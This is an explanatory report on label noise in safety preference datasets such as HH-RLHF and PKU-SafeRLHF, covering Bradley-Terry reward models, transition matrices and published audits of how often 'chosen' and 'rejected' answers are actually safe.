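# Label noise in preference data for safety reward models: how ambiguous "rejected" labels degrade classifiers

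## What does a safety reward model learn from a pair of answers?

Label noise is the mismatch between the labels in a dataset and the facts they should record. In preference data, an annotator, usually a person but sometimes another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen, which makes the other the rejected answer. Developers use these pairs to train reward models, which give a single score to any answer. A safety reward model should give higher scores to less harmful answers, but whether it does depends on what annotators meant when they rejected an answer. The dataset uses the same "rejected" label whether the annotator found the answer dangerous, merely less useful than the other one, or slightly worse than an answer that was also bad.

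### From a choice to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to write more answers that score well. The score replaces human judgement on answers that no human reads. Comparisons are popular because people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

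A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls this a preference model. The paper's public dataset, HH-RLHF, is the main case in the study of label noise in safety data.

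One choice between two answers does not tell anyone what number either answer should get, so training needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their match results. Each contestant has a hidden positive strength, and its probability of winning a match is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e^r, where r is its score, the rule becomes

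P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the logistic loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. The loss is near zero when the model gives the annotator's choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

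Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night. One answer suggests talking to the neighbour, the other suggests drugging the dog, and the annotator chooses the first. A reward model at the start of training happens to score the first answer 0.4 and the second 1.0. The difference is −0.6, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.354, and the loss is 1.037. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has the size 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), here 0.646, with opposite signs for the two answers. An update therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, applied directly to the scores, two updates give:

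| | Chosen score | Rejected score | Difference | Probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 1.000 | −0.600 | 0.354 | 1.037 |
| After one update | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.046 | 0.511 | 0.671 |
| After two updates | 0.967 | 0.433 | 0.534 | 0.630 | 0.461 |

Training changes the scores indirectly, by updating the network's weights. Because the same weights are used to score every answer, an update from one pair also shifts the scores of answers similar to those two. This is how a reward model can score answers that were not in its training data, and also why one bad label can affect more than its own pair.

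The factor 1 − σ sets how much weight each pair has in the training update. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores and rises towards 1 as the model's order contradicts the label more strongly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the factor as largest for pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs that the model already orders as the label does. If a model has learned to score a safe answer 3 points above an unsafe one, a label that agrees with this order has a weight of 0.05, while one that contradicts it has a weight of 0.95.

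The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so it has no minimum. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) notes that reward-model data usually contain each answer in only one comparison. The gaps are therefore limited by disagreement among similar pairs, along with the limits of the network and of training time. If annotators split six to four over pairs that the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Four in ten labels then contradict the model's ranking, but none of them need be a mistake. The Bradley-Terry model treats each label as a draw from a probability, so it already accounts for some disagreement, and only the rest is noise.

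### Why the score has no zero point

Adding 10 to both starting scores in the example gives 10.4 and 11.0. The difference is still −0.6, so the probability, loss and update do not change. The same holds for any constant, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Replacing the reward r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y with r(x, y) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt, changes no comparison between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma and call it a well-known under-specification of this family of models.

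This is a serious problem for safety, because a preference pair carries no information about whether either answer is safe in absolute terms. Suppose a second prompt asks for help with a burglary, and both answers give real help, but one gives somewhat less. The annotator chooses the less helpful answer. After training, this pair can have the scores 0.967 and 0.433, the same as the two answers about the dog. The loss is identical, even though the higher score belongs to a safe answer in the first pair and an unsafe one in the second. The loss therefore sets no cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe". Bai and colleagues write that preference model scores "are not directly meaningful" and compare score differences instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and what happens when they use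 it, and should not read the raw score as an absolute value.

Some developers shift the scores so that their average over the dataset is zero. This creates a zero point, but it marks the average answer, which may itself be harmful in a dataset full of harmful answers. Also, because a single network scores all prompts, the offsets c(x) are not arbitrary in practice, and scores may line up across prompts to some degree, although the pairwise loss does not require it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that scores do have to line up if annotators rate each answer on a scale and the model learns to predict the ratings. The loss then contains a term for the gap between a prompt's mean score and its mean rating, and that term changes when all the prompt's scores shift together.

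A safety classifier judges a single answer as safe or unsafe, so annotators have to label each training answer individually rather than compare two. The most similar model in Lambert's account is the outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution to a problem is correct and learns from individually labeled solutions. The safety classifier converts its raw output w into a probability σ(w) that the answer is safe. If w is 1.0 for the answer that recommends drugging the dog, the probability is 0.73, and since the true label is "unsafe" the loss is −ln(1 − 0.73), about 1.3. Adding 10 to w raises the loss to about 11, because the classifier's labels fix the zero point of its scale. Adding 10 to both scores in a pair would not change the loss of a reward model trained on comparisons.

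The classifier's labels, in turn, don't record which of two unsafe answers is worse. Both answers to the burglar are simply "unsafe", although a developer who wants to steer a language model away from its worst output would want to keep that distinction. A classifier can also be trained on pairs, with every chosen answer as a positive example and every rejected one as a negative. Sun and colleagues propose this as another way to get a ranking, and it may work well for that. But the labels still record which answer the annotators ranked higher, even if the classes are called "safe" and "unsafe".

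Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model. The logistic loss is otherwise the same, so any faults in the labels affect DPO too.

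### What can be wrong with a label

Five invented pairs show the main faults. In each, the label is the order of the second and third columns.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should I store cooked rice? | Leave it on the counter for a week | Cool it quickly and refrigerate it | Random flip: the annotator chose the second answer, and a software error that reverses one record in fifty, whatever its content, reversed this one |
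| Can I mix bleach and ammonia? | Yes, it cleans better | No, the mixture gives off poisonous gas | Inverted label: the annotator did not know the chemistry and trusted the confident answer |
| How long should I boil an egg? | Nine minutes, then cold water | Nine minutes | Both answers are safe |
| How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she is away? | Names a tool for the lock | Names the tool and explains how to avoid witnesses | Both answers are unsafe |
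| Can I take another painkiller? | Gives the correct maximum dose | Declines and suggests asking a pharmacist | Unstated criterion: nobody recorded whether the annotator chose the more helpful or the less harmful answer |

A label can be both randomly flipped and inverted, because the first term describes the cause of an error and the second describes its outcome. A random flip occurs with a fixed probability that does not depend on the pair. An inverted label marks the unsafe answer as chosen and the safe one as rejected. The rice label is both randomly flipped and inverted, but flipping the egg label would not produce an inverted label, since neither answer can hurt anyone. The bleach label is inverted but not random, because the annotator's ignorance would produce the same error on the next question about household chemicals.

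The annotator labelled the egg and burglary pairs correctly. Cold water is a sensible addition, and fewer tips for a burglar are better than more. The labels are wrong only if someone reads them as verdicts on safety. The training update raises the score of the chosen burglary answer just as it raises the score of the advice to talk to the neighbour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of ties among the limits of the Bradley-Terry model, which has no outcome for "equally good" and so forces a strict preference on each pair. Bai and colleagues let annotators state how strong their preference was, dropped the weakest comparisons, and weighted the rest equally, so training also treats a slight preference the same as an emphatic one.

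The painkiller pair is harder to judge because a careful annotator could prefer either answer, depending on which question they are answering. Two annotators answering different questions can give opposite labels without either being wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements "made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure, and possible ambiguity". If the instructions are missing from the record, nobody can check the label against them.

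The last three rows are ambiguous pairs because their labels do not show whether either answer is safe. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "ambiguous" more narrowly, for pairs whose two answers get almost the same score from a group of reward models. If both answers are unsafe but one is far worse, the preference is strong, so the pair is ambiguous only in this report's sense.

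### Random flips, content-dependent noise and the transition matrix

Random flips are the easiest noise to describe because they need only one number, the flip rate. If the rate is below one half, flips pull every preference probability towards 0.5 without changing which answer most labels favour. Content-dependent noise (called instance-dependent noise in the technical literature) has an error rate that varies with the prompt and the answers. Sun and colleagues assume a mild form, in which annotators are never worse than chance and are right more often when the two answers differ more in true quality. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows the chance of a flip to depend on both the content and the relation between the two answers.

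Label noise is dangerous when the errors lean in one direction. If tired annotators favour answers that contain a certain phrase, a reward model that fits their labels will learn to reward that phrase. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which rested annotators would prefer one answer 60 per cent of the time and fatigue raises the figure to 70 per cent. A model that fits the tired annotators' labels exactly scores that answer 0.85 above the other, instead of 0.41. More labels from the same tired annotators would reduce the uncertainty around the wrong figure without correcting it.

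Researchers describe label error with a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that an example of each true class carries each observed label. Here is one for a safety classifier, with invented numbers:

| | Truly safe | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Labelled unsafe | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Each column adds up to 1. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) also puts the true class in the columns; other papers put it in the rows. If annotators label 600 safe and 400 unsafe answers at the rates in the table, they mislabel 60 of the safe answers and 100 of the unsafe ones. They therefore label 640 answers "safe", of which 540 are safe and 100, or about 16 per cent, are unsafe. The 25 per cent in the table is the share of unsafe answers that are labelled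 "safe". Anyone who writes that "a quarter of the labels are wrong" needs to specify which of these two rates they mean.

The matrix is also useful for calculating the probability that an answer is truly unsafe from the probability that annotators label it unsafe. If an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being truly unsafe, annotators will label it unsafe with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.62, and the matrix can be used to recover the 0.8 from the 0.62. This calculation fails if the two error rates add up to 1, because safe and unsafe answers would then be labelled unsafe at the same rate. A common way to estimate the matrix is to find anchor points, which are examples that belong to one class with certainty, and measure how often each label occurs on them.

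A single matrix assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class. Under content-dependent noise, the matrix becomes a function of the example. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that this is much harder because a few constants become a few unknown functions over a space with thousands of dimensions. An average error rate can hide this variation. If annotators err on 2 per cent of 900 easy answers and 30 per cent of 100 difficult medical ones, the overall rate is 4.8 per cent, which is too high for the easy answers and too low for the medical ones.

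Preference pairs raise a further difficulty, which better estimates cannot remove. A pair can be in any of four true states (only the first answer is safe, only the second, both, or neither), but the label has only two values. The matrix now has four columns and two rows, so it can no longer be inverted. This holds even if every annotator is perfect, because a perfect annotator still has to choose between two safe answers or two unsafe ones. If the criterion for a pair is unstated, the correct matrix entries are also unclear until someone establishes which question the annotator answered.

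## What does "rejected" mean in HH-RLHF, and how often is the rejected answer unsafe?

HH-RLHF combines two collections of preference pairs, and "rejected" means something different in each. In the helpfulness pairs, the rejected answer is the one Anthropic's crowdworkers judged less helpful. In the harmlessness pairs, it is the one they judged more harmful, but Anthropic didn't ask them whether either answer was safe. Other researchers have since tried to determine this by labelling answers individually. One team read 4,200 chosen answers from harmless-base, and another had a language model judge both answers in almost 50,000 pairs from the wider dataset.

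### Two tasks with opposite instructions

Bai and colleagues recruited workers through the online job marketplaces Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A worker wrote a message, received two answers, picked one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that can be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

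Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the second task in more detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They told workers to "make the AI behave badly", avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. They had two reasons for asking workers to choose the more harmful of two answers at each turn. A language model's output varies between attempts, so showing two answers gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one. The choices also produced pairs with one answer marked as more harmful, which they needed to train a preference model.

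Because each conversation continued from the answer the worker had picked, helpfulness conversations tended to improve and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could exploit a model as fully as possible. They later concluded that the design had made it harder to train models that were both helpful and harmless, and advised others to let conversations move in the better direction. The design probably affects the labels too, because by the third or fourth turn of a successful attack, the assistant has already gone along with something harmful, and both of its next answers are likely to do the same.

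Neither team defined harm. Ganguli and colleagues considered it too complex and subjective, so they let each worker decide what counted as harmful. Bai and colleagues also let workers judge helpfulness for themselves, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They selected workers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations, assuming that people who write well also judge well. They later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers on about 63 per cent.

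Bai and colleagues call the 63 per cent agreement between researchers and workers poor, although they suspect that the 320 comparisons were an unusually bad sample. Choosing at random would produce 50 per cent agreement. If both groups were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 63 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 75 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that every comparison has a right answer, which is not true when the two answers are equally good.

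The team dropped the weakest preferences, which removed many near-ties. Pairs of harmful answers in which one was clearly worse stayed in the data, as did pairs of harmless answers in which the worker clearly disliked one.

The dataset has three parts, which differ in the models that wrote the answers:

| Part | Source of the answers | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to imitate its own behaviour under a "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
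| Rejection sampling | The answers, usually out of 16, that an early preference model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with human feedback and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

These figures add up to 118,000 helpfulness pairs and 44,000 harmlessness pairs, so about 73 per cent of the data is about helpfulness. Almost all the harmlessness pairs come from the base model, which had no training on human preferences. Ganguli and colleagues found that models that were only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless were not significantly harder to attack than models without the prompt. When such a model answers the same harmful request twice, it will often comply both times or misunderstand both times, but the worker still has to pick one answer.

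### How the worker's pick becomes "rejected"

Suppose a worker asks for a joke about a colleague's weight and gets two answers, one mildly unkind and one vicious. The worker picks the vicious one as more harmful. Anthropic has to reverse this choice to train a preference model that scores less harmful answers higher, so the vicious joke becomes "rejected" and the mildly unkind one becomes "chosen".

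The reversal loses no information, because with two answers the less harmful one is the one the worker did not pick. But the new names are misleading, since harmless-base labels this unpicked answer "chosen". The worker never approved of the unkind joke, and only found the other answer worse. Someone who downloads the dataset and sees the joke under "chosen" could easily take it for an example of good behaviour.

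A harmless-base label therefore supports only the conclusion that one worker, using their own definition of harm, found the rejected answer more harmful than the chosen one by more than the smallest margin. A helpfulness label reflects a judgment about usefulness and honesty. If a developer merges the two collections without recording where each pair came from, every pair becomes ambiguous because the criterion behind its label is unknown.

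### What an audit of the chosen answers found

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what the chosen answers in harmless-base contain. They first read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories. They then drew a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations and sorted these 4,200 by hand:

| Category | What the assistant did | Share | Approximate number |
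|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful and gave advice | 11.8% | 496 |
| Unhelpful | Failed to perform: wrote nonsense, misunderstood, repeated the question or asked for more information | 44.5% | 1,869 |
| Harmful | Answered the harmful request explicitly, or expressed harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% | 1,835 |

The auditors counted an answer as "acceptable" only if the assistant declined to engage with the attack and did so for the right reason. They did not question the workers' ideas of what was harmful. An assistant that gave no stolen credit card numbers because it failed to understand the request would count as unhelpful. The 11.8 per cent is therefore the share of good refusals and explanations. The share of answers that did no harm is much larger, 56.3 per cent, because it also includes unhelpful answers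 like this one.

Some answers fit none of the categories well. Chehbouni and colleagues also grouped the workers' prompts by topic, and one of the ten groups contained prompts that would not lead a model to say anything harmful. One worker asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time only flows forward. A sensible answer to either question is harmless and is neither a refusal nor a failure, but the worker still had to mark one of the two answers as more harmful.

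With 4,200 conversations, random sampling error for the harmful share is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The auditors' judgement is a larger source of uncertainty. They labelled each conversation only once, so their rate of disagreement is unknown, and they acknowledge that several opinions per conversation would have been better. The boundary between "unhelpful" and "acceptable" looks especially hard to draw, since a model that says it doesn't know how to help with a burglary could be refusing or confused. Moving answers across that boundary would not change the 43.7 per cent.

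Chehbouni and colleagues call the harmful category an "illusion of choice" because the workers were picking between a bad answer and a worse one. The auditors did not label the rejected answers, but we can draw some conclusions about those in this category. If the chosen answer is harmful and the worker ordered the pair correctly, the rejected answer is harmful too. If the worker ordered the pair incorrectly, the rejected answer may be safe, in which case the label is inverted. Either way, the pair does not contrast a safe chosen answer with an unsafe rejected one. At most 56.3 per cent of harmless-base pairs can have that contrast, and the true share is lower because some of the remaining pairs have two safe answers.

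The rejected answer in harmless-base is therefore unsafe in at least 43.7 per cent of pairs, if the workers ordered the pairs in the harmful category correctly. The audit sets no upper limit, because the rejected answer in the other 56.3 per cent of pairs could be unsafe or could be harmless but worse than the chosen one.

### What a filter found in both answers

Finding out which of the four possible states a pair is in requires labeling both answers. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* to get clean pairs for DPO, in which the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. They took 49,388 pairs from the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, where each conversation is one message and one answer, and 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a newer safety dataset whose annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GPT-4o-mini, a small language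 model from OpenAI, classified every answer as safe or unsafe under a policy that covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

| | HH-RLHF, single-turn | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 49,388 | 43,452 |
| Chosen answer judged unsafe | 6.6% | 82.2% |
| Rejected answer judged safe | 87.2% | 2.1% |
| Pairs kept | 3,969 (8.0%) | 6,962 (16.0%) |

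HH-RLHF pairs tend to fail the filter because the rejected answer is usually safe, while PKU-SafeRLHF pairs tend to fail because the chosen answer is usually unsafe. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often a pair has both problems, but their figures are enough to calculate it if the filter's only criterion was a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

For HH-RLHF, the chosen answer is safe in 100 − 6.6 = 93.4 per cent of pairs. The filter kept 8.0 per cent, in which the rejected answer is unsafe, so both answers are safe in the remaining 85.4 per cent. The rejected answer is safe in 87.2 per cent of pairs altogether. Subtracting the 85.4 per cent leaves 1.8 per cent in which the rejected answer is safe and the chosen one is not. Finally, the chosen answer is unsafe in 6.6 per cent of pairs, and taking away the same 1.8 per cent leaves 4.8 per cent with two unsafe answers. The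 same steps give the figures for PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Type of pair | HH-RLHF, single-turn | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Ambiguous | 85.4% | 1.8% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | 4.8% | 81.9% |
| Safe | Unsafe | Correctly ordered | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Inverted | 1.8% | 0.3% |

Ambiguous pairs make up about 90 per cent of the HH-RLHF sample and 84 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF sample. There are roughly 900 inverted labels in the HH-RLHF sample and 140 in the PKU-SafeRLHF sample.

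The assumption about the filter affects the small cells most. If the filter also dropped duplicates or very long answers, some correctly ordered pairs would be missing from the 8.0 per cent. Each percentage point of missing pairs would take a point from "both safe" and from "both unsafe", and add a point to "inverted". An inverted pair needs an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one, so inverted labels cannot exceed 6.6 per cent in HH-RLHF or 2.1 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF, whatever else the filter did. By similar reasoning, at least 80.6 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs have two safe answers, and at least 80.1 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs have two unsafe ones. Even without the assumption, then, ambiguous pairs far outnumber inverted ones.

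### Are the labels inverted?

A pair with two harmful answers is labelled correctly if the less harmful one is chosen, as in the burglary pair. Kumar and colleagues describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted" because the chosen answer is often harmful itself, but their own figures do not support this description. Reversing every label would correct about 0.3 per cent of the pairs and mislabel the 16 per cent that are now in the right order.

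Their example from PKU-SafeRLHF is also atypical. A user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen answer talks about where to hide the plate, and the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. Kumar and colleagues read the chosen answer as assistance with a crime and the rejected one as harmless. On that reading, the pair is inverted, which is the rarest of the four types.

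Their account of HH-RLHF has a similar problem. They write that the rejected answer in HH-RLHF is often the safer one, because "rejected" means less helpful. The judge, however, rated 93.4 per cent of chosen answers safe, against 87.2 per cent of rejected answers. It rated only the rejected answer safe in 1.8 per cent of pairs. When both answers are safe, a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot show which is safer.

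Kumar and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is "I'm sorry, I'm not able to provide Senator Warren's home address to you." They point out that training on such pairs would teach a model to prefer compliance to refusal. This worry is reasonable, since most developers would want the refusal. But neither answer contains an address, so a judge that checks for harmful content could label both safe, which would make the pair ambiguous.

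Whether the Warren label is a mistake depends on which task the worker was doing. In the helpfulness task, a worker might have preferred an assistant that sounded willing. In the red-teaming task, the same label would mean that the worker found the polite refusal more harmful than the offer to help, which is hard to explain except as a mistake. Kumar and colleagues treat it as a helpfulness label, but the prompt looks more like a red-teaming attempt.

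Inverted labels are rare in the sample as a whole but more common among the pairs from which a model could learn about safety. In HH-RLHF, the two answers differ in safety in only 9.8 per cent of pairs, and in almost one in five of these the safer answer is labelled "rejected". In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure is about one in fifty. Removing the ambiguous pairs from HH-RLHF and trusting the remaining labels would leave a small dataset with many errors. Some of these errors probably come from helpfulness pairs, because workers looking for help had a reason to prefer a full answer to a refusal.

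### What the filtering figures leave open

The 49,388 pairs that Kumar and colleagues filtered include helpfulness pairs, so we can't conclude that 87.2 per cent of the rejected answers in harmless-base are safe. In a helpfulness pair, a safe rejected answer is not an error. Harmless-base has only about 42,000 pairs, and the whole dataset has about 44,000 harmlessness pairs, so at least 5,000 of the filtered pairs must be helpfulness pairs. The real number is probably far higher, because many harmlessness pairs come from later turns of a conversation and are not in the single-turn part.

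The judge found 12.8 per cent of rejected answers unsafe across the single-turn sample, but the share could be much higher among the pairs that workers labelled for harm. If 27 per cent of the sample's pairs are harmlessness pairs, as in the full dataset, the sample contains about 13,300 of them. The judge found about 6,300 unsafe rejected answers and 3,300 unsafe chosen ones. If all of these are in harmlessness pairs, the rejected answer is unsafe in about 47 per cent of those pairs and the chosen answer in about 24 per cent. Both assumptions are guesses, and a larger share of harmlessness pairs would lower both percentages.

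The 24 per cent is also well below the 43.7 per cent of chosen answers that Chehbouni and colleagues found harmful. One likely reason is that single-turn pairs come from the start of an attack, before the conversation has deteriorated. The definitions also differ. The auditors found theft and privacy among the topics of the red-teaming prompts, but neither is one of the four headings in the judge's policy.

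The judge also makes mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 200 answers that several language models had given to prompts from safety benchmarks. They selected 100 answers that the judge had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe. Two of the authors then labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settled their disagreements:

| | Humans: safe | Humans: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
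| Judge: safe | 87 | 13 |
| Judge: unsafe | 1 | 99 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 93 per cent of the answers, more than any of the three other models the team tried. But 13 of its 14 errors were unsafe answers that it had labelled safe. If the same error rates applied to the rejected answers in HH-RLHF, about 24 per cent of them would be unsafe instead of 12.8 per cent.

However, there is no good reason to expect the same rates, because they depend on which answers are being judged. The 13 per cent is the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong, which depends on how many of the answers are unsafe. Among answers to cooking questions, it would be close to zero. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge called only 2.1 per cent of the rejected answers safe, so even if all of those verdicts were wrong, it missed at most 2.1 per cent of the rejected answers.

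Judge errors could account for all the apparent inversions in PKU-SafeRLHF. If both answers in a pair are unsafe and the judge misses the harm only in the rejected one, the pair will look inverted. About 82 per cent of the dataset's pairs have two unsafe answers, so this error would need to occur in only one in 250 of them to produce the 0.3 per cent of pairs that appear inverted. That figure is therefore little evidence that any label in the dataset is truly inverted. The large cells are much more reliable, and a judge that tends to miss harm would, if anything, have underestimated the share of unsafe answers.

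### Why published noise rates differ so widely

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97 per cent of HH-RLHF is noisy, the highest single figure that any paper in this group presents as a noise rate for the dataset. No human checked the labels for this estimate. It comes from Cleanlab, a software library that compares each label with a trained classifier's prediction and flags the label if the two conflict strongly enough. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 samples.

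That total is about twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF, and Pan and colleagues define their task as predicting a label for one prompt with one answer. They therefore seem to have split each pair into two samples, one labeled "chosen" and one labeled "rejected". They give few details of the estimate, but no other explanation fits the count as well.

Once the pairs are split, a classifier no longer sees the other answer in the pair, but the label still depends on it. Suppose that each answer's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that workers always choose the better of two answers. The best strategy for a classifier that sees one answer at a time is to predict "chosen" above 0.5 and "rejected" below it. It will be wrong about the chosen answer when both answers in a pair are below 0.5, and wrong about the rejected answer when both are above 0.5. Each case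 occurs in a quarter of pairs, so a quarter of all labels will contradict the best possible classifier even though the workers made no mistakes.

The share rises towards one half if the two answers in each pair are of similar quality, as they often are when the same model wrote both. A flag rate of 39 per cent might therefore come from a dataset with few errors and many close pairs, but it could also come from one with many errors, and one cannot tell which from the flag rate alone. Cleanlab's result also depends on the classifier, since a poor one will disagree with correct labels.

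The other datasets that Pan and colleagues examined fit this explanation. The estimate is 47.77 per cent for SHP, another collection of human comparisons, but 3.58 per cent for HelpSteer and 6.09 per cent for UltraFeedback, in which annotators rated each answer on a scale. A rating describes a single answer, so a classifier that sees only that answer has a fair chance of predicting it.

Five figures for HH-RLHF can now be put side by side:

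| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | About 320 comparisons from the test data | Researchers and workers disagreed on about 37% |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 4,200 chosen answers in harmless-base | 43.7% harmful |
| Kumar and colleagues | Rejected answers in 49,388 single-turn pairs | 87.2% judged safe |
| Calculated from the figures of Kumar and colleagues | The same 49,388 pairs | 1.8% inverted |
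| Pan and colleagues | 321,600 samples, probably single answers | 38.97% flagged by Cleanlab |

These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Two people can disagree about a pair of equally safe answers, which adds to the first figure but not to the fourth. A harmful chosen answer adds to the second figure, but if the rejected answer is worse, the pair is labeled correctly, not inverted. A helpfulness pair with two good answers adds to the third figure and may add to the last, even if the worker made no error.

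The 37, 39 and 44 per cent figures measure unrelated things, so averaging them would be meaningless even though they are close. Only the 1.8 per cent figure measures how often the label prefers the less safe answer, and it comes from a sample that is probably mostly about helpfulness.

The figures for PKU-SafeRLHF differ even more. Pan and colleagues estimate that 1.44 per cent of its labels are noisy, while the judge that Kumar and colleagues used classified 82.2 per cent of its chosen answers as unsafe. The noise estimate probably refers to the dataset's severity ratings, which Pan and colleagues used in their experiments and which describe how harmful a single answer is. An annotator can rate two harmful answers accurately and correctly mark the less harmful one as chosen, so a chosen answer can be unsafe even when the labels are right.

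## What happens when "rejected" is read as "unsafe"?

A developer who needs a safety classifier but has only preference pairs can label each chosen answer "harmless" and each rejected answer "harmful". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with harmless-base in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*. The classifiers they trained on these labels were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

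### Taking the pairs apart

Each record in harmless-base holds two conversations that usually differ only in the assistant's last answer. Zhu and colleagues turned each record into two examples, labeling the conversation with the chosen answer 0 (harmless) and the one with the rejected answer 1 (harmful). They also added each last answer without the preceding conversation, under the same label.

In one of the conversations, a user asks how to drug someone at a bar, and the assistant makes suggestions for two turns. This conversation entered the new dataset as "harmless" because a worker had judged the alternative answer worse.

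Zhu and colleagues had no true classes to compare these labels with, so they estimated the transition matrix from how often similar texts had the same label:

| | Truly harmless | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmless | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Labelled harmful | 49.8% | 49.8% |

The two columns are identical. According to this estimate, an example has a 49.8 per cent chance of being labelled "harmful" whether it is harmful or not, so nobody can recover the true classes from the labels.

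They also condensed the matrix into a single number, which they call data credibility:

credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

T is the transition matrix, I is the identity matrix (the transition matrix of a dataset without errors) and K is the number of classes. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two classes and error rates a and b, the formula simplifies to 1 − √((a² + b²)/2). Error rates of 0.498 and 0.502 give 0.500, or 50.0 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

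A score of 100 means that every label is right, and 0 means that every label is reversed, so a dataset with a score of 0 could easily be repaired by flipping all its labels. A score of 50 is harder to interpret. A dataset would also score about 50 if all its harmless examples were labelled correctly and 71 per cent of its harmful ones were labelled incorrectly, but every "harmful" label in it would be correct. The split labels look worthless because the columns of their matrix match, which can't be seen from the score alone.

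Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small language models, Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), as classifiers. When trained and tested on the raw split labels, BERT was 49.72 per cent accurate and GPT-2 was 50.28 per cent accurate.

### Where the wrong labels come from

Zhu and colleagues blame the split for the low credibility, because both conversations in a pair can be harmful but only one of them gets the label "harmful". In the burglary pair from the first section, both answers help the burglar, but the split labels the one that only names a tool "harmless". The egg pair has the opposite problem, because the split labels one of its two harmless answers "harmful". Since every pair gets one label of each kind, exactly one label is wrong whenever both answers belong to the same class.

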